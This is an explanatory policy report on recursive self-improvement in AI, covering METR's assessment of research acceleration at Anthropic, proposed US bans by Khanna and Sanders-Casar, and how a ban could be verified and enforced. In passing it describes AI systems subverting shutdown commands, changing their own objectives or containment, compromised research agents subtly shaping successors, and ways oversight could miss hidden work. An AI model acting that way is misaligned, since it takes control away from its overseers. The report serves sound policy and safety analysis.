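# Governing recursive self-improvement in AI: bans, government audits and the national-security objection

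## What is recursive self-improvement, and how close are developers to it?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. It was a thought experiment for decades, but by 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and other frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) were reporting that their models did a growing share of the work of building new ones. Lawmakers had also begun to propose bans and controls. Whether any of those proposals makes sense depends a good deal on what is happening inside the companies, and there is little public evidence about that.

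The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked alongside Alan Turing. In a 1965 passage, Good imagined a machine that far outdoes every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

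Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions from more than two dozen works and credits the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2007 he used it to describe "seed AI", a single program designed to understand itself and rewrite its own code. Present usage is more about organisations. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats RSI as a property of a whole research system, including its staff, computing infrastructure and testing procedures as well as its models.

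Companies disagree about how much automation counts as recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reserved the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and wrote, "We are not there yet." Others use the term whenever AI feeds back into improving models, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

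### Three degrees of automation

At least three different situations go by the same name, and a law aimed at one of them could easily hit another.

In the mildest form of recursive self-improvement, AI assists researchers. People do the research and use models to write code, find bugs and summarise results. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that this has gone on for years. GPT-5.3-Codex is a typical case. When OpenAI released it in February 2026, the company claimed that the model had helped to build itself. The model did useful work, but people were running the project. In a statement that Dean Ball reproduces in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, OpenAI described researchers using the model to monitor and debug its own training run and to analyse how its behaviour differed from that of earlier models.

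At a later stage, people choose the research goals and judge the results, and AI does nearly everything in between. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* of November 2026, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI and reserves "RSI" for full automation with no human intervention.

"Full" recursive self-improvement here means only full automation, in which AI systems decide what to investigate, investigate it, and train a successor that does the same.

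The borders are blurry in practice. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR (an organisation that tests AI models), has proposed milestones that make them testable in principle, and Cunningham includes these in his collection. At "adequacy", AI systems could just barely keep a field going with no people in it. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed up progress. No company will remove all its researchers to test which milestone it has passed, so outsiders have to infer the answer from indirect measures.

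In October 2026, RAND, an American policy research institute, published *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which offers a taxonomy of RSI-relevant activity. The report found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That finding is limited to disclosed systems, and the report also found no systematic reporting by the industry on how much of its research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how far model improvements trace back to ideas from AI. The available figures are scattered ones that companies chose to publish.

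### What the developers report

The most quoted figure is Anthropic's claim that its model Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its shared codebase. Tom's Hardware pointed out that this and the figures published with it are self-reported and unaudited, and that they came out days after the company had filed to go public. Code output is also a poor measure of research. Anthropic's typical engineer merges about eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity and not quality.

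Anthropic tests each new model internally by asking it to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. This is a large gain on a real AI engineering task, but running time is easy to measure, and much research can't be scored so simply.

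In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to measure research more directly. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. The Los Angeles Times explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a given task from start to finish on a high-level prompt, under human supervision. A person still picks the task and writes the prompt, so the 26% describes research under human direction and doesn't mean that Anthropic is a quarter of the way to a closed loop. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so they are not an independent assessment.

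OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028, a goal that The Indian Express mentions in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The target is evidence of OpenAI's intentions, but it reveals very little about the present state of the work.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far came in November 2026. Anthropic had let METR examine its internal data for about 11 weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interview its staff. METR wanted to find out how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the change AI had caused.

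METR estimates that AI capabilities on well-specified tasks have been improving "around twice" as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. In passages reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR adds that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If that means 80% of the added speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old rate, though the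 figures behind this calculation are uncertain.

Anthropic's estimates had been lower. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In September, as Mowshowitz notes, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document published with a model) gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR got a higher number because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. So part of the disagreement is about which models to count, and people outside the company could not have counted the newest ones.

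METR itself names several problems with the doubling figure, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. METR also thinks its figure could turn out too low if automating more research tasks speeds things up further. Ball, who now works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity, adds another problem in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, which is that training accounts for only part of the compute developers use. They have also enormously increased the compute they use to run models, which produces AI-written code, synthetic data and analysis. On his reading, some of what looks like cleverer AI is the result of using more compute.

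Staff surveys make the acceleration look far larger. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees with access to the company's strongest internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as without AI. METR rightly treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls with little effort, and a researcher who finishes one job sooner may then have to wait for the next bottleneck. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing.

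The larger problem is that outsiders can't check the work. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that this makes checking harder but argued, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That argument is fair, but it leaves readers taking METR's word for it, and Salvaggio notes METR's close ties to the industry it monitors. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic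 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. The exact factor of two is less certain, and it applies to only one company. METR learned that the gains come mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, with "some signs" that autonomous contributions will matter more soon. That is still some distance from a closed loop, but Ball reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

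### When would the loop sustain itself?

Going twice as fast is not the same thing as an intelligence explosion. For progress to feed on itself, each gain in AI capability has to raise research productivity by more than the next gain gets harder to find. Burtsev writes this as a ratio, which works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much a small gain in capability would boost later AI research if nothing got in the way. χ is the fraction of that boost that survives review, experiments and training, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes over the same small gain. Improvements compound from one generation of models to the next if the formula's value is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

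Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better model could raise research productivity by 10%, but slow human review and a shortage of chips cut that gain to 5%. Meanwhile, the easy discoveries have been made and the next step is 8% harder. R is then 5/8, or about 0.6, and the boost fades. If the company fixes its review process so that the gain is 9%, R rises to 9/8 and each gain leads to a slightly larger one, even though the model is no smarter than before.

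The ratio R doesn't include the baseline pace of research. A company can double its speed by hiring more people and buying more chips while R stays well below 1. R can also rise above 1 while the company's progress still looks ordinary. METR's doubling is therefore not enough to determine whether the loop at Anthropic sustains itself. To determine that, someone would have to estimate *a*, χ and σ over several generations of models.

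Burtsev's model also limits how fast gains can compound. A gain must be built into a finished successor before it can contribute to further improvement, so gains multiply by R at most about once per development cycle, however quickly research runs. They can also dwindle as a line of research is exhausted. But improvements that pass between companies can raise R above 1 for the industry as a whole even when it is below 1 at every company, which is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor developers one at a time.

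Burtsev notes that Tom Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related threshold from economic elasticities (how strongly one quantity responds to a change in another). In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He published this in September, before METR's findings, and he admits that forecasters, possibly including himself, have repeatedly underestimated AI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that the automation of AI research "has only just begun" and that nobody knows at what point friction will slow it down. METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

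### Why restrict it, and what would a restriction cost?

The usual case for restricting RSI starts with speed. The AI Security Institute warns that if models improve faster than people can test them, dangerous capabilities in hacking or biology could arrive before anyone has measured them or built safeguards. A second worry is that a flaw in one model could pass into its successors, because each generation shapes the next more as AI does more of the work. Someone could also introduce a flaw deliberately. Research agents already have insider-level access to a developer's code, data and models, and Sarma and colleagues point out that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence future systems. A third worry is concentrated power. Developers keep unreleased models stronger than anything the public can use, and a self-sustaining loop would widen that gap and increase the power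 that comes with it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that pursuing autonomous RSI is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

Ball argues the other side. People have long used technologies to make more and better versions of those technologies (smiths used iron to make iron), and he sees almost no evidence that AI has gone beyond that. Better AI for chemistry and biology could bring new materials and medicines as well as new dangers. A ban would also hurt safety research, because every frontier developer relies on capable models to monitor other models, tighten security and study how AI systems work inside. Ball has an obvious interest as an OpenAI employee, but his point about safety research is hard to dismiss. He doesn't defend the closed loop, and he wants laws that keep people in practical control of AI development.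 He also supports audits and outside evaluators inside the companies. He opposes a ban wide enough to cover the ordinary use of AI in AI research, so much of his disagreement with people who want a ban is about how much automation the law would allow.

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed three main kinds of tool. A ban would forbid some or all of the work by which AI systems build their successors. Government audits would require a model to pass an examination before its developer may use or release it. The third kind, which includes compute caps, checkpoints and delays, would limit how much computing power AI systems get for AI research or how quickly that research may proceed. The national-security objection to all three is that a country that restrains its own developers will lose to a rival that does not.

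## What exactly would a ban prohibit?

In September 2026, members of the US Congress proposed two bans that would cover recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban recursive self-improvement until a regulator allows it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban AI above a certain level of capability, and to stop most frontier development in the meantime. Neither proposal is law. All three politicians talk about the same danger, but a company could easily comply with one ban while violating the other.

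### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Khanna, a California Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, announced his bill on 28 September. Common Dreams reported that he had "announced plans" to introduce it, but there is no public record that he has done so and no public text of the bill. Khanna gave CNBC a summary, which Stan (2026) sets out in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*.

The bill would ban models that recursively self-improve or that change, on their own, their core objectives, their containment or the controls that let people shut them down. The ban would last until federal guardrails exist and a new agency approves the activity. In effect this is a licensing rule, because the work is illegal only until a company gets permission.

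The agency would write safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, and audit the most capable ones. It would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency. The agency would also set standards for sealed test environments, air gaps (physical separation from outside networks) and kill switches. It would regulate the advanced chips that developers use, and companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. The bill also calls for the administration to seek enforceable international agreements and use targeted export controls against China and other adversaries. Khanna says he drew on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, and not on requests from AI executives.

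Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, as would those who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity.

Most of these penalties would be easier to apply than the ban. A prosecutor could prove that an engineer switched off a log much more easily than that a model "recursively self-improves", and public accounts of the bill differ on what that covers. In Stan's account, the ban applies to a model that improves itself *or* changes its own objectives or controls. Common Dreams describes it as covering AI that is *capable* of improving itself *and* modifying its objectives without human input. Only the Common Dreams wording would ban a model that could do both but never has.

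Khanna explains the term more narrowly. The day before he announced the bill, he described recursive self-improvement on NBC as "AI that isn't being trained anymore by human beings", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. He added that nobody can build it yet. If the bill follows that definition, its central ban would not stop anything that companies are known to do today. That may be what he wants, since he argues that governments should act before companies acquire the ability.

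### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September without releasing its text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted. By the time they published the text on 23 September, the definition of superintelligence had changed.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defined superintelligence as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The office's press release of the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, added systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown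 commands.

The 23 September release, available as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, drops the word "match" from the definition of superintelligence. It now defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance and capabilities "across most domains", or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The release now mentions subverting shutdown commands only as one of the abilities that a new department would make companies remove.

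Dropping "match" matters because the earlier wording would arguably have banned artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could have quoted that remark against OpenAI under the first definition, but it would be much weaker evidence under the second.

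The ban on superintelligence is permanent, but companies would first feel the pause, which would begin at once and cover "advanced AI systems". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's section-by-section summary defines these as systems trained on 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) or more operations. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A Congress or president who disliked AI could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

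After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence.

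People who violate or try to circumvent the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk, this means forced dissolution, in which the company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business.

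The definition of superintelligence doesn't mention self-improvement, but Casar told reporters that the bill targets it, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In the release, he said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The bill seems to cover self-improvement through a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which includes the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify one's own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with these characteristics, but Stan describes the ability to change one's own functions as a warning sign to watch for. If Roll Call is right, the bill might apply to existing models, since a model that can write training code could in principle alter itself if given access to its own weights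 (the numbers that training adjusts). If Stan is right, the department would only watch such a model.

### Two earlier proposals

The Sanders-Casar ban resembles one that the Future of Life Institute proposed in a public statement in October 2025. The statement called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of an earlier Sanders bill, quotes the statement. Unlike the Sanders-Casar ban, the statement's prohibition could end, but a statute would have to specify who declares that scientists agree and how to measure public support.

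At a 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists set a red line against AI that can replicate or upgrade itself unless a person explicitly approves the step and helps to carry it out.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes this red line twice, in different wording. The shorter version forbids AI systems to copy or improve themselves without human approval. The longer version says they should not be *able* to do so without human approval and assistance, so a person would have to take part in the work and developers would have to make sure that the model couldn't do it alone. A legislature that copied this red line into law would have to choose between the two versions.

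### Activity, capability or missing approval

Khanna's ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) mainly prohibits an activity, so an inspector can look for it before anyone has built something dangerous. But the activity resembles ordinary computer science. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that make the products of research more efficient, for example by speeding up training, from RSI, which "points the research process at itself". The paper also finds it unclear how well existing self-improving systems can make frontier research more efficient. Academics who build such systems to find out would be doing, fairly literally, what the ban prohibits. Khanna's agency would focus on four large companies, which might spare university groups, but the ban as summarised does not exempt them.

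A ban on a capability, such as the permanent one in the Sanders-Casar bill, applies whether people or machines did the research, so a company can't escape it by renaming the process. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the bill, thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and objects to taking that chance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

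A company might discover that it had built a superintelligence only by testing the finished model, and by then it would already have broken the law. The bill tries to address this by requiring plans in advance and by tying the pause to training compute, which a company can estimate before it starts. But training compute is a poor guide to self-improvement, because it doesn't measure how much of the research AI did and leaves out the compute that developers use to run models.

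The International Dialogues red line depends on whether a person approved, as does the part of Khanna's bill about models that change their objectives or controls "on their own". A company can easily document approval, and an inspector can check the documents. Whether approval protects anyone depends on what the person did before giving it.

### One laboratory under each rule

Comparing three hypothetical laboratories helps show where each rule goes wrong. All three train models above the 10^25 threshold. In the first, people do all the research and use AI only as a coding assistant. In the second, AI completes a quarter of the research tasks from a high-level request, while people pick the tasks and approve the results. This is close to how Anthropic described itself in August 2026. In the third and most extreme, AI does nearly everything and a manager signs off on each new model without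 studying it.

| Rule | Coding assistants only | AI does a quarter, people approve | AI does nearly everything, a manager signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's ban, on his own explanation | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Khanna's ban, read broadly | Possibly forbidden | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sanders-Casar pause | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sanders-Casar permanent ban, or the 2025 statement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed until the model is superintelligent |
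| International Dialogues red line | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed if the signature counts |

The middle laboratory is legal under Khanna's explanation, because people still train the models, with a lot of help. Under a broad reading of "recursively self-improve", it would be illegal, because the model writes training code, the code produces a better model, and the better model writes better code. A laboratory whose engineers accept suggestions from a coding assistant is running a weaker version of the same loop. The summary doesn't say how much of the work AI must do before it counts as recursive self-improvement. Ball objects to the kind of wide ban that the broad reading would create.

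Khanna's clause about objectives is also hard to apply if one of the delegated tasks is to redesign the reward signal, the score that training pushes a model to increase. The AI would then change its successor's objectives but not its own, and whether that breaks the rule depends on whether the successor counts as the same model. A ban that treats them as different models would miss most of what people mean by recursive self-improvement, because developers generally improve AI by training new models.

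The Sanders-Casar pause treats the three laboratories identically. It would shut down work at the mildest one until the department is ready, but let a fully automated laboratory continue if its models stayed just under the threshold. Supporters could fairly answer that a pause is supposed to be blunt, and that the department's rules would draw finer distinctions later. Those rules don't exist yet, so no one can know whether the middle laboratory would get its charter.

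The permanent ban restricts none of the three until one of them builds a superintelligence, but its penalties also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate" it. A company that publicly names superintelligence as its goal might therefore be breaking the law long before it succeeds.

The International Dialogues red line requires human approval of the improvement itself, but the people at the middle laboratory approve only results. A reviewer there could pass forty experiments one at a time without ever approving the model that came out of them. The red line also bans unapproved copying, which, read literally, covers an agent that starts a second instance of itself to split up a job. Requiring separate approval for every such copy would be absurd.

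In the extreme laboratory, a signature would satisfy a rule that requires only human approval, even though no person understands what the company is building. Companies would be under pressure to move toward this arrangement. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected that once AI could run whole research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people "by all means". Slow human review is also one of the frictions that, in Burtsev's formula, keep improvements from compounding. Approval is therefore most likely to become a formality when real review would be most useful.

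A legislature could require meaningful approval from a reviewer with the time, information and authority to refuse. It would then have to specify how much time and what information. If it required an hour per experiment, a company could comply even if the reviewer barely looked at the experiment during that hour.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues found the same difficulty when they interviewed 25 AI researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits and other parts of industry. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the interviewees were split on whether red lines (limits that should trigger a major response if crossed) were a good idea.

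A forecasting researcher described the central problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. For instance, a law could ban any model that scores above 90% on a test of research skill. The rule would be clear, but a model that passed the test might be a mediocre researcher, and one that failed might be dangerous. A vaguer rule against "autonomous self-improvement" would match the risk more closely, but nobody knows how to measure such improvement. One participant thought the definition of self-improvement was so loose that it might even cover compiler optimisation (automatically tuning code to run faster).

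Others worried about verification, which a researcher at a frontier company called "a nightmare", or about timing, since a red line could come too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. Another frontier researcher suspected that the industry might reach automated AI research and find that it was "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have done harm without any benefit. A former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a better argument for them than it sounds, because a crude rule is hard for a company to argue its way around, and outsiders can see when someone has broken it.

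The paper states that almost all participants favoured some kind of transparency measure, and five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often before the interviewer had asked about it. They wanted transparency because a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would miss systems kept for internal use. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve more of their advanced coding and research systems for such use, out of public view.

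The interviews are more useful for their arguments than for their numbers. The sample was small and not random, and ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. Working alone, the first author developed the categories for the answers, and the team used Claude to sort transcripts for the charts. The interviews also took place a year before either bill appeared and before most of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. The study also shows how hard it is to define research-automating AI. Its definition covered any system able to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models, and by 2026 an ordinary coding assistant met it.

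### Can a law work with an imprecise line?

The best reply to these doubts is that law often works with imprecise lines. Drivers have to take "reasonable care", and American merger law forbids deals that may "substantially lessen competition". Neither phrase has an exact meaning, so courts and regulators work it out case by case. Speed limits are exact but only loosely connected to danger, and they are still worth having. A ban on recursive self-improvement would likewise only need to catch most of the dangerous projects without stopping too much else.

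This reply is weaker when people can go to prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. The Sanders-Casar bill sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for building AI that exceeds humans "across most domains", but there is no agreed list of domains or way to compare AI with humans. The 10^25 threshold would be much easier to defend in court, although it is less closely tied to the danger.

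Khanna's approach looks more workable here, at least in summary. The criminal penalties in the summary are mostly for concrete acts, such as disabling a kill switch, and an agency would handle the harder task of defining recursive self-improvement. The agency could publish rules, review a project before it begins and change the definition as research methods change. Much would depend on the agency's judgement, and the full text might be less carefully drafted than the summary suggests.

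Any such agency would have to know how much research AI is doing without people. Rep. Whitesides's office says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a separate proposal that bans nothing, would authorize federal evaluators to request developers' internal metrics on AI-driven development, including estimates of the work that AI completes without human review. Unreviewed work may be a better basis for a legal definition than "recursive self-improvement", because a company can at least try to count it, but lawmakers would still have to define "review".

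## Could a government enforce a ban at home, and have earlier technology bans held?

Even with a good definition of recursive self-improvement, an agency would still have to catch people doing it, which is much easier when the project is large. Training a frontier model takes a building full of chips, which is hard to hide from a government with search powers. But one person, or increasingly one AI agent, can come up with a better training method, and a researcher can test many such ideas on hardware that would fit in a cupboard.

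### What inspectors could see

A government enforcing a ban could most easily start with the chips. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work). A handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A government could track chips from factory to buyer, compare sales records with electricity use, and require data centres to log how many chips each customer used and for how long.

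Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026) is much more pessimistic. He ranks technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them, with nuclear weapons the easiest, biological weapons in the middle and AI the hardest. He argues that training a large model on rented cloud computers looks the same as running a weather forecast. That is true from a satellite, but a domestic enforcer can also demand the cloud company's customer records and read the code. Koonin argues mainly against trying to restrain AI worldwide, and he accepts that domestic oversight can make a country's own companies more transparent and accountable.

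People are the other good source of evidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing forbidden research. The list is meant for an international agreement, but much of it is ordinary police and regulatory work, such as interviews, search warrants, sting operations and on-site auditors. Researchers tend to write down their ideas and results, so a search would often find written evidence.

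Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known companies, he favours automated code review and also suggests resident auditors, like the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

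For now, a government would have a manageable number of people to watch. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that Scher co-wrote, puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, with perhaps a few hundred critical to frontier work. A company that broke the ban would have to keep many of these people quiet while the government offered them money to talk.

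That advantage shrinks as AI takes over the research, because fewer people know what is going on. Scher points out that AI systems are also easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers. But inspectors could read everything an AI agent writes without raising the privacy objections they would face if they did the same to employees.

Published results would help a little. Some researchers would probably keep publishing out of conviction, and a model that suddenly improved for no declared reason would look suspicious. But nobody can predict a model's abilities precisely from what went into it, so Scher treats an unexplained jump only as grounds for an investigation.

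A government would have a better chance of enforcing a ban if it concentrated on the frontier developers, because there are only a few of them, they have known addresses and large payrolls, and they want to sell their products openly. Even if it couldn't find a small secret laboratory, it could still stop these companies from training a new frontier model.

### What inspectors would miss

Much of the progress in AI comes from work on a far smaller scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, that were used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates the compute behind each innovation's original paper. About half of the innovations needed no more than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The team that invented the transformer, the design behind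 nearly all current language models, trained its models on one machine with eight older chips. Scher calls clusters of this size "effectively undetectable".

Barnett counted the experiments in published papers, so his figures omit failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and anything that closed companies did not publish. The hardware used for a typical innovation also grew about 2.1-fold a year, and if that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need the equivalent of around 1,000 H100s. An inspector is much more likely to find 1,000 chips than eight, although researchers short of chips would presumably learn to do more with fewer.

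Another weakness of small experiments is that their results often don't hold up in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab, reviewed past advances and found that the biggest ones took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A secret laboratory might therefore have many promising ideas but no way to learn which ones work in frontier models. Scher suggests checking the code of every big training run on monitored chips for undeclared methods, which could catch a secret group trying to use its discoveries on someone else's large cluster.

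A ban would be hardest to enforce against a company that has legal reasons to own chips and run AI agents. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a data-processing program 30% faster. The program serves the company's customers, but it also prepares training data for the next model. The log would accurately record a routine software job. Whether the job was also AI research depends on what the company does with the program afterwards, which power meters and chip purchase records would not show.

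Inspectors who could read project plans and question staff would do better, but they would still have to judge purpose case by case in companies that produce enormous amounts of AI-written code. Automated review could narrow the search, but someone would have to check that it covers all the code and that nobody has tricked the reviewing model.

### How long would a compute threshold hold?

Compute is the easiest thing for an enforcer to measure, but the amount needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms and data. Estimates of how fast it falls vary widely.

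*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models, that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or falls about 2.7-fold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a 2- to 6-fold fall each year. The highest estimate, a halving every two months, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher both work. MIRI's researchers want governments to prepare for a halt soon, which gives them a reason to stress how quickly enforcement will get harder.

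Other estimates also leave the rate uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but called the method "quite unreliable". Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found that they ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, though he says his guess might change from day to day. Companies often don't disclose their training compute, benchmarks go out of date quickly, and none of the estimates he reviewed fully captures improvements from post-training, the later stages of training that produce reasoning models.

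The differences matter a great deal to an enforcer. The table shows how long a threshold would last if each rate continued, assuming that chip speed and the length of training runs stay constant.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a 10,000-chip run to fit on 8 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Epoch AI, low end | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3-fold | Barnett, low end | 2.1 years | 6.5 years |
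| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 7 months | 1.7 years |

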